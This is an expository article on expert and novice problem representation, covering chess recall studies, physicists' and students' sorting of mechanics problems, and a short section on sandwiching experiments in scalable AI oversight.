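# How experts and novices represent problems, and what an assisted novice can borrow

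## Problem representation and the question of borrowing expertise

A problem representation is a solver's internal picture of what a problem contains, what kind of problem it is, and what one could do about it. Psychologists have compared the representations of experts and novices since at least the 1960s, at first in chess and later in physics, medicine and many other fields. They commonly find that two people can read the same description of a problem and represent it differently.

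In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked physicists and students to think aloud about how they would find the maximum compression of a spring when a block falls onto it from some height. One physicist thought of conservation of energy as soon as she read that the block dropped from a height. She then looked for a clear start and finish, and for any friction that would keep the law from applying. One student, who had an A in the basic college course, noticed gravity and a spring. He recalled a formula for each (F = Mg and F = −kx), saw that both contained F, and set them equal. Both formulas are correct, but the two forces balance where the block could sit at rest on the spring. A falling block moves past that point before it stops, so his equation doesn't give the maximum compression.

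The spring, the block and the word "dropped" are surface features, meaning objects, words or layouts that anyone can read off the problem. Conservation of energy is the deep structure, the principle that governs the solution. Chi and colleagues suppose that the physicist got from the surface features to the principle so early because she had a schema, a structure in memory that links the signs of one type of problem to the knowledge and steps for solving it. Doctors have schemas called illness scripts, which cover who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body and what signs and symptoms it produces.

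A cue is a feature that indicates which category a case belongs to. Some cues are plain to see, while others are inferred cues, which the solver has to work out from background knowledge. For example, if a problem describes two separate wheels that suddenly couple and mentions nothing else acting on them, a physicist may infer that no outside force is at work. The problem doesn't state this, but it points to conservation of momentum. Savelsbergh (2002) holds that the features that matter in physics, as in many conceptual fields, are generally inferred, and that seeing why they matter already takes some understanding of the problem.

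### How researchers compare experts and novices

In this research, "novices" and "experts" are people with low and high measured skill in one domain, but researchers draw the line between them in very different places. Schunn and Nelson (2006), in *Expert-Novice Studies*, describe a classic comparison in which physics professors were the experts and graduate students the novices. When Chi and colleagues had people sort problems, the experts were advanced doctoral students and the novices were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. A physics graduate student could therefore count as either. Some researchers reserve "expert" for people with at least ten years of focused practice, and a "novice" may be a layperson who has never studied the subject. A result about what novices can learn from an explanation holds, at best, for novices at about the level of those studied.

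One of the simplest methods is to show people a display for a few seconds, cover it, and ask them to copy it from memory. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes electronics technicians who could redraw large parts of a complex circuit diagram, while novices could not. The technicians saw several resistors and capacitors as one amplifier, so they had less to keep in mind than someone who saw each part separately. Psychologists call such a group a chunk, meaning a set of elements that a person holds in long-term memory and recognises as one unit.

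Sorting tasks show how people classify problems. The researcher puts each problem on a card and asks people to group the problems that have similar solutions. They do this without pencil and paper so that they can't work out the answers first. Physicists tend to group the problems by physical principle, while students tend to group them by objects such as springs and ramps.

In a think-aloud study, people talk while they work or watch, and the researcher analyses the transcript. In an example from the National Academies chapter, experienced and new teachers watched a lesson on three screens showing the left, centre and right of the classroom. One experienced teacher noticed that the students were at their desks and busy although she had heard no bell, and decided that they must be an accelerated group. A new teacher watching the same lesson could tell only that the students were getting ready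 for class.

Thinking aloud reveals only what people can put into words. Much of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which they use but have not stated or cannot state. Schunn and Nelson regard this as a hallmark of expertise, and as a reason to study experts at work instead of asking them to list what they know. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess masters, wrote that with experience "abstraction is replaced by perception". This may partly explain why experts cannot always state what they know. A master just sees what a beginner has to work out, so the master may have no steps to report. Getting better at seeing or hearing distinctions through exposure and practice is called perceptual learning.

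Eye tracking records where a person's gaze rests (each rest is a fixation) and for how long, so it does not depend on words. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis in which experts made shorter fixations than non-experts and directed more of them at the areas that mattered for the task. In *Eye-tracking biomarkers of clinical expertise in ECG interpretation* (2026), a study of people reading electrical traces of the heart, experts reached the diagnostic regions sooner and made fewer fixations within each one, but they made more fixations than novices over the whole trace because they checked more of it. A researcher who had only the total count might have concluded that experts were less efficient. *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception* (2013) also notes that single studies find effects in both directions. A gaze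 record also does not show what the person recognised where their gaze rested.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be experts, and better instruments cannot fix this weakness in comparisons of skill groups. Experts are usually older than novices, chose the field and stayed in it, and differ in many ways unrelated to the skill being studied. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* (2020) reports that critics speak of a "grey hair index", because the probability of grey hair also separates the two groups. Experts are also hard to find. Chi and colleagues had eight in their first sorting study and two in the study with the falling block. Without random assignment, a comparison can show that experts sort, look or remember differently, but not that the difference causes their success. Sorting by principle might make physicists good at physics, or it might be a by-product of having solved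 thousands of problems.

Training studies avoid part of this trouble. Researchers take ordinary participants, control what they practise, and watch them improve over a few hours. According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026), however, the tasks are artificial and do not capture skills that take thousands of hours to develop.

Giving novices an expert's way of representing a problem can test whether that representation contributes to expert performance. If they then do better than similar novices who did not receive it, that is evidence that it does. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the representation may not have mattered, or it may have mattered but been lost when it was put into words.

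### Borrowing and acquiring

An assisted novice is a novice who judges or acts with an explanation, an adviser or a tool at hand. The novice borrows expertise by doing better while the help is present, and acquires it by still doing better on new cases once the help is gone.

This distinction predates present-day AI. In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), Salomon, Perkins and Globerson separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* it, which appear when the person later works alone. They argued that both depend on how mindfully the person takes part. In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon described the later effects as durable and generalizable. So a test of whether someone has acquired expertise has to come after the help has ended and use problems that are new to the learner.

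Some invented figures show why the two need separate measurements. Suppose two novices answer 100 new true-or-false questions in each of three rounds. In the second round, an adviser gives them an answer and an explanation for each question, and gets 80 right.

| | Alone, before | With the adviser | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice A | 55 | 80 | 56 |
| Novice B | 55 | 76 | 68 |

Novice A copies every answer and scores 25 points higher with help in the middle round, but keeps only 1 point of that gain afterwards. Novice B tries each question before reading the explanation and sometimes sticks with a wrong answer. B therefore scores 4 points lower than A in the middle round, and A would look like the better student from that round alone. But B keeps 13 points of the gain afterwards.

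Something similar happens in ordinary schooling. Students can do well on practice problems because they know which chapter the problems came from, and therefore which formula to use. The National Academies chapter describes their unpleasant surprise when an examination mixes problems from the whole course. The students had relied on chapter headings to classify the problems, which an expert can do unaided, and had mistaken that help for their own skill.

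It also matters whether the novice has to produce an answer or judge someone else's. Many people can check a finished crossword that they could not have filled in. But a judge has to deal with wrong answers that look right, and a fluent explanation may make them more convincing. Novice A's 80 points involve no judging, since they are the adviser's own score. A third novice who corrects 10 of the adviser's 20 errors and wrongly overrules 4 of the 80 correct answers would score 86. Scoring higher than the adviser is evidence of judgment, and a study that compares assisted novices only with unassisted ones will miss this evidence.

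### Parts of expert judgment

Facts are probably the easiest part of expertise to hand over, but they are not always what gives the expert an advantage. The National Academies chapter describes a study in which historians and gifted high-school seniors took a test of facts about the American Revolution. Many of the historians specialised in other periods or regions and knew only a third of the answers, and several students outscored several historians. When both groups then had to make sense of conflicting documents, the historians did far better, including those who specialised in medieval or Asian history.

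What the historians had was some mixture of other things. Research on chess, physics, medicine, chick sexing, laser building and circuit wiring bears on seven parts of expert judgment:

- knowing where to look, as an experienced reader of heart traces goes early to the regions that bear on the diagnosis;
- naming the governing principle, together with the conditions under which it applies, about which textbooks tend to be much less explicit than about the principle itself;
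- following and checking steps that somebody else has written down, which may take a good deal less than choosing them;
- a large store of patterns, which early studies of chess experts put at tens of thousands of chunks;
- inferred cues, such as the absence of an outside force;
- manual skill, in handling a tool, a component or a live animal;
- knowing when an answer is wrong, or when a question has no answer.

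For each of them, we can ask what the expert has that the novice lacks, what happened when someone told or showed it to the novice, and how long the transfer took.

A person can have one part without another, as a puzzle from the same chapter illustrates. Someone saws a board in two. One piece is two-thirds as long as the whole board, and the other is four feet longer than the first. How long was the board? Experts and some students quickly realise that no such board can exist. Other students set up the equation and get a length of minus twelve feet. Each line of their algebra follows from the one before. A judge who could only follow and check steps would have no reason to object until the last line, and perhaps not even then.

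### The same question in AI oversight

People who study how to supervise AI systems need to know what a novice can borrow, because they expect the supervisor to be the novice. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suspected that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, had absorbed enough about symptoms and remedies to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, although by default it tended to imitate them. She wanted to find out how people who know less than a model can get its best advice and recognise it when they do. To practise on this problem, she proposed sandwiching, an experiment in which a model is more capable than the non-experts who oversee it and less capable than the experts who check the result. The task is to help the non-experts reach the experts' judgments. For example, people who cannot code might supervise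 a model that writes short programs, or people with one language and a dictionary might supervise a translator. The aids she had in mind, which would let a novice borrow expertise in the sense used above, included models that explain technical terms and models that give their reasons in simpler words connected to what the overseer already understands.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a research design and ran a first, simplified trial, with encouraging results. In the full design, non-experts may question the model freely but get no help from experts, including anything the experts wrote earlier. The experts assess the results at the end. Laypeople are suitable stand-ins because they have a capable adviser they cannot fully trust and no straightforward way to be certain of any decision, and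 Bowman and colleagues expect everyone to be in that position with more capable future models. In the experiment, however, an expert can catch mistakes before they do harm. Laypeople also lack only knowledge that other people have and have had years to explain in textbooks and elsewhere, whereas someone overseeing a system more capable than every expert may lack knowledge that no human has ever had. Success among laypeople is therefore a weaker reason for confidence about the harder case than failure would be for concern.

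## Chess masters remembering positions

Chess federations rate tournament players by their results, usually on the Elo scale, so psychologists who study chess can measure skill instead of inferring it from a job title. Masters are rated roughly 2200 or higher. A class A player, rated around 1900, is a good club player about two classes below master.

In the 1940s de Groot studied why masters choose better moves. He found that they looked no further ahead than weaker players and considered about as many moves, but the moves they considered were better. He also tested players' memory by showing them a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then removing it and asking them to set it up on another board.

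Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that a grandmaster in de Groot's study put 93 percent of the pieces on the right squares after seeing a position for 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest subject, who was about class A, barely managed half. Simon and Chase (1973), in *Skill in Chess*, give about 72 percent for players just below master and 33 percent for novices. They also report that when the pieces are scattered at random, everyone places only three or four correctly, which is evidence against the idea that masters simply have better memories.

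In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a class A player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it, looking again as many times as they needed to get everything right.

| Correct after the first five-second view | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24–26 pieces | 16 pieces | 8 pieces | 4 pieces |
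| End game, 12–15 pieces | 8 pieces | 7 pieces | 4 pieces |
| Nine further positions from master games | 81% | 49% | 33% |

The master did worse on the first middle-game positions than de Groot's masters had. Several of those positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he could not get the "sense" of them. His score rose on nine further positions that did not interrupt an exchange. He recognised the actual game in four of the nine, always within a second, but he placed only slightly more of the pieces in those games (83 percent) than in the others (79 percent). On random boards all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones.

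### Finding the edges of a chunk

Chase and Simon's explanation starts from short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. Suppose it has five slots. A beginner who fills each slot with a single piece remembers five pieces. A master who fills each with a familiar group of four or five pieces remembers 20 to 25, which is most or all of a middle-game board. A random board has hardly any familiar groups, so the master has to store pieces almost one by one.

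This arithmetic shows that chunks could produce the master's score, but not that he used them. Chase and Simon therefore looked for a sign of where one chunk ended and the next began. In a copying task, the player reproduced a position on an empty board while the original stayed in view to his left, and he could look at it as often as he liked. They assumed he would take in one chunk per glance. The gap between two pieces was seldom more than two seconds when he placed them without looking back, and averaged about three seconds when he looked back in between. The memory task had no such glances to mark the boundaries, so they used pauses of more than two seconds instead.

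To check this rule, they recorded how each piece was related to the one placed just before it: whether either attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on neighbouring squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pieces placed in quick succession had several of these relations far more often than expected by chance. For pieces placed after a long pause, the rate was much closer to chance. The pattern of relations within a single glance correlated 0.89 with the pattern for short pauses in the memory task, but only 0.18 with that for long pauses. Players seem to have grouped pieces into the same kind of unit in both tasks.

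More than three quarters of the master's chunks contained one of three standard patterns: a chain of pawns defending one another, a castled king behind its pawns, or a cluster of pieces of one colour. Some chunks were more abstract, such as a queen and rook converging on the enemy king from different parts of the board.

The counts did not quite fit the theory, however. Chase and Simon had expected everyone to recall about the same number of chunks, but in middle games the master recalled 7.7 and the beginner 5.3. The master's chunks were also larger, averaging 2.5 pieces against 1.9. He recalled about 1.45 times as many chunks, and they were about 1.3 times as large, so number mattered at least as much as size. He may have combined chunks into larger structures, or he may have worked out where the remaining pieces ought to stand. The second possibility is serious, because de Groot had found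 that someone who just sets up the typical position from master games gets more than 44 percent of the pieces right. Later experiments fit the original idea better in one respect. Gobet notes that when he and Simon used the two-second rule on masters recalling several boards, they found chunks of up to 15 pieces.

### From a pattern to a move

In Chase and Simon's theory, the stored patterns that help players remember positions also help them choose moves. Each pattern serves as the "if" part of a rule. A player recognises the pattern, a move associated with it comes to mind, and the player looks ahead to check whether the move works. *Templates in Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) gives a simple example: if there is an open file (a column with no pawns on it), consider moving a rook onto it. This would explain why de Groot's masters considered better moves without considering more of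 them, and how strong players can play well in very fast games, which leave little time to look ahead. The recall experiments support only the claim that players store patterns, though, because they record where players put the pieces and not which moves occur to them.

Chess masters are usually estimated to have memorized 50,000 patterns of pieces, a figure that comes from work on a computer program called MAPP (Simon and Gilmartin, 1973). The program recognized stored patterns on the board through a series of tests, such as which piece stood on which square. It kept a pointer to each pattern in a short-term memory of limited size, then used the pointers to rebuild the position. MAPP rebuilt positions better than class A players but worse than masters, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin calculated that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000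 patterns to match the highest human scores. An educated English speaker knows a roughly similar number of words.

The range is wide partly because each additional pattern improves recall less than the one before. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes a later program whose recall rose with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns. If ten times as many patterns added 20 percentage points to recall, overestimating a master's recall by 6 points would double the estimated number of patterns. The figure of 50,000 is reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

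### Other accounts of the master's memory

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this approach overemphasized patterns. In his theory, SEEK (for search, evaluation and knowledge), masters win because they search ahead more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and know more. They remember the gist of a position, as a set of common themes or as a variation on a familiar type. Holding also thought the estimate of 50,000 chunks was too high. One chunk might represent a formation in either colour, which would halve the number, and the same formation elsewhere on the board, which would reduce it further.

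Gobet and Simon used mirror images to test whether chess players remember pieces on particular squares or only the relations between pieces. Reflecting a position preserves every attack and defence, so players who store only relations should remember the reflection as well as the original. Players who store pieces on particular squares should do worse, especially when left and right are swapped and a castled king ends up on the unusual side. The researchers showed 25 players normal and reflected positions for five seconds each. Masters recalled 77 percent of the pieces when left and right were not swapped and 63 percent when they were, while class A players recalled 35 and 28 percent. Players lost about 10 percentage points on average when left and right were swapped, and a program that stored patterns only on specific squares lost about 11.

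This is good evidence against the idea that players store chunks independently of their location on the board, but weaker evidence against Holding's proposal about colour. When Gobet and Simon reflected positions from top to bottom, so that White's formations appeared where Black's usually stand, the players did not do reliably worse. Gobet and Simon reject both of Holding's reductions, but their human data do not rule out the one about colour.

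An experiment by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma is harder to explain as memory for gist. He built boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original corner. No single theme could describe such a board, yet players recalled it about as well as a real position. When he instead swapped two quarters of a single position, players remembered the moved pieces very badly.

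Chess masters keep a small advantage over weaker players when recalling random positions, contrary to the textbook claim that they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group did better than the weakest in 12. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, in which the master placed about two pieces and the beginner three. With only three players, that study was unlikely to detect a small effect. Players rated 400 points higher recall about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, tested 36 players and still found an effect of skill after randomising both where the pieces stood and which pieces were on the board.

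Chunking theory can explain this, because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance. Theories based on gist explain it less well, since a random board has no gist to remember.

Other experiments went against the original chunking theory. If a master holds a position in short-term memory, a demanding task straight afterwards should drive it out. Neil Charness had players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the position, sometimes while doing another task, and their recall fell by only 6 to 8 percent. Even finding the best move in another position made little difference. Players must have stored something in long-term memory within a few seconds, but according to the theory, storing a single new chunk there takes about eight seconds.

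Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts have a long-term working memory. With practice, they prepare mental places to file new information so that they can find it quickly. Ericsson had studied this in people who trained themselves to remember long strings of digits. One, a runner, turned groups of digits into race times and filed them by position in the list. Ericsson (1988), in *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, reports that demanding tasks between hearing the digits and repeating them had essentially no effect on the runner's recall.

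In chess, the mental places might be the 64 squares. Ericsson and William Oliver tested a player just below master strength, who looked at a position for five seconds and then had to say what stood on any square they named. He was right 96 percent of the time and took about 1.4 seconds to answer. Gobet objects that players would have to file the pieces implausibly fast. To file a full set of 32 pieces in five seconds, they would have about 0.16 seconds for each, while the other memory experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. Masters can place about 70 percent of a 26-piece position, or 18 pieces, after seeing it for one second. The objection doesn't apply if players file whole groups of pieces, but then their recall depends mostly on recognising the groups.

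Gobet and Simon's own answer was the template, a large chunk for a familiar type of position, such as one that arises from a particular opening. It has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for whatever varies, including other pieces, likely moves and plans. A player can fill a slot in about a second, so five seconds are enough to record what is distinctive about a position. A master shown several boards in a row need only remember one template for each, which may be why masters can manage four or five boards before their recall drops off. Gobet concludes that template theory fits the evidence best, but he is not a neutral judge because he co-invented it. The experiments he compares mostly test memory, so they count against Holding's account of how masters remember positions much more than against his claim that masters search better.

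### Teaching a beginner to recall positions

Ericsson and Harris tried to train a beginner to remember chess positions as well as a master does, without giving her a master's knowledge of the game. Their subject, an undergraduate known as BB, knew only the names of the pieces and how they move. In hour-long sessions about three times a week, she looked at about ten middle-game positions for five seconds each and tried to set each one up again from memory. Ericsson reports that she began by recalling 18 percent of the pieces, or nearly five, which is normal for a beginner, and completed 43 sessions before the end of the semester. Psychologists usually cite the finished study, which lasted about 50 hours, as showing that her recall came close to a master's.

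If so, BB acquired in months a skill that masters develop over years of play. But she had practised replacing pieces, not choosing moves, so her high recall score is no evidence that her chess improved. Computer models can also recall positions well without being able to choose moves. MAPP recalled positions better than class A players, but it simulated only players' memory. Later programs needed an extra set of rules linking patterns to moves before they could suggest one. In people, good recall of chess positions may be mostly a by-product of having studied the game.

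Learning 50,000 chunks at eight seconds each would take roughly 111 hours. The true figure must be higher, because this leaves out forgetting and the time it takes to come across the patterns, but it is still a small fraction of the time masters spend on chess. Gobet argues that players also have to build templates, learn which moves and plans go with which patterns, and connect all of these to one another. A weaker player can take a good move from an adviser without doing any of this, but will need the adviser again in the next position.

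### Hours of practice and the dispute over talent

Simon and Chase thought that it takes 10,000 to 50,000 hours to store enough patterns to play at master strength. Players' own estimates are of the same order, averaging 11,000 hours to reach a rating of 2200, according to *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, an online article that summarises the research. Rated players without a title reported an average of about 11,700 hours in total, FIDE masters (the lower of the two titles) about 19,600, and international masters about 27,900.

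Individual players vary widely around these averages. One reached 2200 after about 3,000 hours, while another needed more than 23,000. Either something besides practice matters, or some hours of practice are worth more than others. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) states one side of the dispute in its title, but it also points out that Simon and Chase never denied a role for talent and expected it to interact with practice.

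Chess talent is probably not a better memory in general. In 1927 three Russian psychologists, Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik, gave leading masters several tests, including one of visual memory. Gobet and Simon recount that the masters did better than other people only when the material involved chess. Fast learners might instead get more out of each game they study, or have had better coaching.

The data on practice hours can't settle this. They usually come from players' memories of how much they practised. In *The role of practice in chess*, for instance, Gobet asked 104 players in a questionnaire how many hours they had practised alone and in groups. People who improve quickly may also enjoy the game more and so practise more, in which case some of the link between hours and strength exists because stronger players choose to practise more.

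### When a familiar pattern hides a better move

Stored patterns can also mislead experts. Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known sequence of five moves and a less familiar one of three, and asked for the shortest win. Many found the familiar sequence and then missed the quicker one, although they said they were looking for it. Eye tracking showed that they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the solution they had already found.

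The players had the skill to find the shorter mate, since others of similar strength found it when Bilalić and colleagues changed the position slightly so that the familiar sequence no longer worked. In the original position, the familiar pattern quickly gave the players a good move, but it also influenced where they looked next without their noticing. A strong player's sincere report that they looked for a better move is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

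## Physicists and students sorting mechanics problems

A chess master's patterns consist of pieces on a board, which a beginner can also see. But in mechanics, the pictures alone don't reliably show whether two problems need the same law.

Suppose a block starts from rest at the top of a frictionless slope that is 5 metres high and rises at 30 degrees. Conservation of energy gives its speed at the bottom in one line. The block's potential energy at the top, mgh, all becomes kinetic energy, ½mv², at the bottom. The mass cancels, leaving v = √(2gh), which is 10 metres per second if we round g to 10. If the problem is to find the block's acceleration instead, the direct route is Newton's second law, F = ma. The force along the slope is the downhill part of the weight, mg sin 30°, so the acceleration is g sin 30°, or 5 metres per second squared.

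If we make the slope steeper but keep its height the same, the acceleration changes and the final speed does not:

| | 30° slope | 60° slope |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the bottom | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Acceleration | 5 m/s² | 8.7 m/s² |
| Time to reach the bottom | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

A student who puts both questions in a pile called "slopes" is sorting by a surface feature. A physicist would probably put the speed question with falling blocks and roller coasters, and the acceleration question with problems about ropes under tension.

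Newton's second law also gives the speed. A block that accelerates at 5 m/s² down the 10-metre, 30-degree slope reaches 10 m/s (from v² = 2as). Most physicists would still prefer energy, which takes fewer steps and also works on a curved slide, where the acceleration changes. But an answer key that allowed only one principle for the speed question would be too strict.

### What the piles had in common

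In the first of their four studies, Chi and colleagues took 24 problems from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters, and typed them on cards without diagrams. Eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates sorted the cards by how they would solve the problems. They then sorted the cards again and explained their piles.

The two groups' sorting was similar on most measures. The doctoral students made 8.4 piles on average and the undergraduates 8.6. In both groups, people's second sorts closely matched their first, so the undergraduates were not grouping cards at random. The doctoral students were slower on the first sort, taking about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

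Seven of the eight undergraduates paired two problems about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired one of those problems with a spring problem, because conservation of energy solves both. Six undergraduates had a pile for springs, four had one for inclined planes and three had one for pulleys. Six doctoral students had a pile for energy principles and six had one for momentum. The two groups' categories overlapped, since two doctoral students also had a pile for springs and two undergraduates had one for momentum.

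The more expert group may have taken longer because they built more representations of each problem. John McDermott and Jill Larkin proposed that a solver builds up to four in turn: the words, a sketch of the objects, an idealised version with forces and energies, and the equations. The undergraduates may have sorted by the sketch, while the doctoral students went on to the idealised version. Chi and colleagues preferred a different account, in which a few early features suggest a category and the category then guides the rest of the reading. In their fourth study, one physicist named her first candidate principle after reading, on average, only 20 percent of a problem.

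### Separating the picture from the principle

In ordinary textbook problems, the objects described often go with particular physical principles. If every spring problem in a set is also an energy problem, sorting by object and sorting by principle can produce the same piles. Chi and colleagues therefore assembled 20 problems for their second study in which the same objects appeared with different laws. In two of them, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. The wording is identical up to the last sentence, which asks either for the tension in the rope (a force problem) or for the man's speed when he lands (an energy problem).

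Chi and colleagues report how four people sorted these cards. A student who had taken one mechanics course described one pile as "always a block of some mass hanging down", and it mixed two force problems with two energy problems. His "Conservation of Energy" pile contained two problems that the researchers had deliberately worded in terms of energy, although the main principle in each was conservation of momentum. So a student can name a principle without recognising it in the problem.

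A fourth-year physics student sorted the problems by law but subdivided them by object, making separate piles for force problems with springs, pulleys and slopes. A graduate student made three piles named after laws, but put four problems in different piles than the researchers had predicted. A professor disagreed with the researchers' classification on only one problem.

With only one person at each level, the apparent steady progression from objects to laws is closer to an illustration than a test. Before sorting, the professor had also spent some time thinking about how he would solve each problem, as part of the fourth study. The researchers also did not treat all disagreements alike. They attributed the graduate student's four to gaps in his knowledge, but used the professor's sort to confirm their own classification.

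### What "inclined plane" brings to mind

The name a person gives a pile of problems does not show what that person knows about them. In their third study, Chi and colleagues therefore gave two experts and two novices 20 category names, with three minutes on each to say everything they could about such problems and how to solve them.

One novice, asked about inclined planes, mentioned the angle, the mass and height of the block, whether there was friction, and the two coefficients of friction. He brought up conservation of energy only at the end, and not as a way to solve a problem. One expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy and said when each applies. She then mentioned much the same features as the novice.

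The researchers rewrote what people said as if–then rules, similar to those Chase and Simon proposed for linking chess patterns to moves. One expert's rules included "if the plane is smooth, use conservation of mechanical energy" and "if it is not smooth, use the work done by friction". Most of the novices' rules were for finding another quantity, such as the mass of the block. Some included no action. For example, one novice knew that it matters whether the block is at rest but didn't say what to do with that information.

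This evidence, which comes from four people, suggests that the novices knew the facts about slopes but not how to get from those facts to a method, or when that method works. An expert can state such a rule in one sentence, so it is a good candidate for borrowing. But a novice who borrows "if the plane is smooth, use conservation of energy" still needs to notice that the question asks for a speed and not an acceleration.

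### Cues that are not printed in the problem

The problem of the block falling onto a spring comes from the fourth study. Two physicists who had often taught introductory mechanics and two students read the same 20 problems. They had to state their "basic approach" to each problem and name the features that led them to it.

The physicists almost always named a law, and they agreed on nearly every problem. Their three apparent disagreements arose mostly because one of them said "work" when friction removed energy, while the other counted this as a special case of energy conservation. The students could not answer at this level. They either described problem solving in general, such as looking for formulas and relating things to one another, or started writing equations for the particular problem.

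The features they cited hardly overlapped either. The students named friction, gravity, pulleys, slopes and springs. Apart from springs, the physicists named things like "before and after situations", "no external force" and "don't need details of motion". These are inferred cues, and Chi and colleagues tried to trace them back to the wording of the problems:

| In the problem | What the physicist infers | Law |
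|---|---|---|
| A girl on a motionless merry-go-round throws a rock | There is a clear before and after, and nothing outside interferes | Conservation of momentum |
| A block drops from a known height onto a spring | There is a clear before and after, with a known starting state | Conservation of energy |
| A rope reaches its breaking point | The question concerns a single instant | Newton's second law |

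These links are partly guesswork, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, and they come from one professor, whose sort had also confirmed the classification in the second study. The links still show why a single cue is rarely enough. "Before and after" points to both momentum and energy, so the physicist has to check what else is acting to decide between them.

In a separate task, Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, and the novices had also circled nearly all of them. This suggests that students already notice the important words and that a teacher would add little by underlining them, although judging difficulty is not quite the same as choosing a method.

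Students miss what the words of a problem imply. Sometimes the cue is something the problem leaves out, such as an outside force, so nobody can underline it in the text. A teacher can explain that no outside force acts on two particular wheels, and a student can follow the explanation and solve that problem. But the next problem will involve different objects, and the student will have to work out again whether anything outside acts on them.

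### Working forward and working backward

Experts and novices may also reason in different directions. Larkin, McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon (1980), whom Chi and colleagues cite, described experts as working forward from the known quantities in a problem and novices as working backward from the quantity they need to find.

The slope problem can show the difference even when both people use Newton's law to find the speed. The novice starts with the unknown, v, and looks for a formula that contains it, such as v² = 2as. To find a, he turns to F = ma, which requires the force. He gets the force from the weight and the angle, then substitutes back to find v. The expert starts with the weight and the angle, finds the acceleration, then finds the speed. Both use the same equations, but the novice has to remember his unfinished goals while he works.

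Chi and colleagues attribute forward working to recognising the type of problem. Once a physicist decides to use conservation of energy, her schema supplies the general form of the equation (energy at one point equals energy at another), and she only has to fill in the terms. If this is right, telling novices to work forward won't help much, because they don't yet know which steps lead to the answer.

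Working forward or backward may not itself be what separates experts from novices. An expert can't ignore the goal, since the two problems about the man on the rope differ only in the unknown. Chi and colleagues accept this, and say only that the unknown matters less to experts than deciding which principle applies. The order in which people write equations may also not show all their planning, because someone can think backward from the goal and then write the solution forward. Textbook problems are also routine for a physicist, who might work backward too on a problem as unfamiliar to her as the slope is to a beginner. To separate expertise from familiarity, researchers would have to give experts and novices problems that each group finds equally hard.

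### Experts misled and novices using principles

Later studies found the same difference in sorting, but it was less clear-cut. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) asked people to judge whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on deep structure but did clearly worse when surface features were similar. Novices relied mostly on surface features, though under some conditions they could use the deep structure.

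Hardiman and colleagues then compared novices with the same amount of experience and found that those who relied more on principles in their reasoning sorted more like experts and scored higher on problem solving. This is better evidence that sorting by principle matters than a comparison of students with physicists. But stronger students might just do both well, so researchers have also tried teaching students to sort by principle.

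Mason and Singh (2011) ran by far the largest of these comparisons, reported in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*. They asked 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors to group 25 mechanics problems on paper and explain their groupings. The researchers then rated each group of problems as good, moderate or poor, using the judgments of three professors as a guide. A good group had to be based on a principle of physics.

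Students in the calculus-based course, mostly future engineers, physicists and mathematicians, put 34 percent of the problems in good groups. Students in the algebra-based course, mainly future health professionals, did so with 19 percent of the same problems. The graduate students did better than both classes, but their scores overlapped a good deal with those of the calculus students. The professors were well ahead of the graduate students, and that gap was larger than the one between the graduate students and the calculus students.

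Mason and Singh conclude that it is wrong to call all introductory students novices and all graduate students experts, as Chi and colleagues had done. That seems right, but the two groups still differ, even though they overlap. Even the better introductory class put only about a third of the problems in good groups, just after learning the relevant physics. The gap between graduate students and professors also suggests that people keep getting better at sorting by principle for years after they pass advanced mechanics courses. Teaching the subject may be part of the reason, although professors are also a selected group.

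The ratings may understate what some students knew. In an interview, one student said he preferred the label "friction" to "force" because so many problems involve forces that the word seemed vague. The researchers rated labels like "friction" as moderate at best, yet students sometimes chose them even when they knew that Newton's second law would solve the problem. Professors were more confident than students that a broad category was the useful one. They also listed a problem under two principles more often, either because both were needed or because either would work alone.

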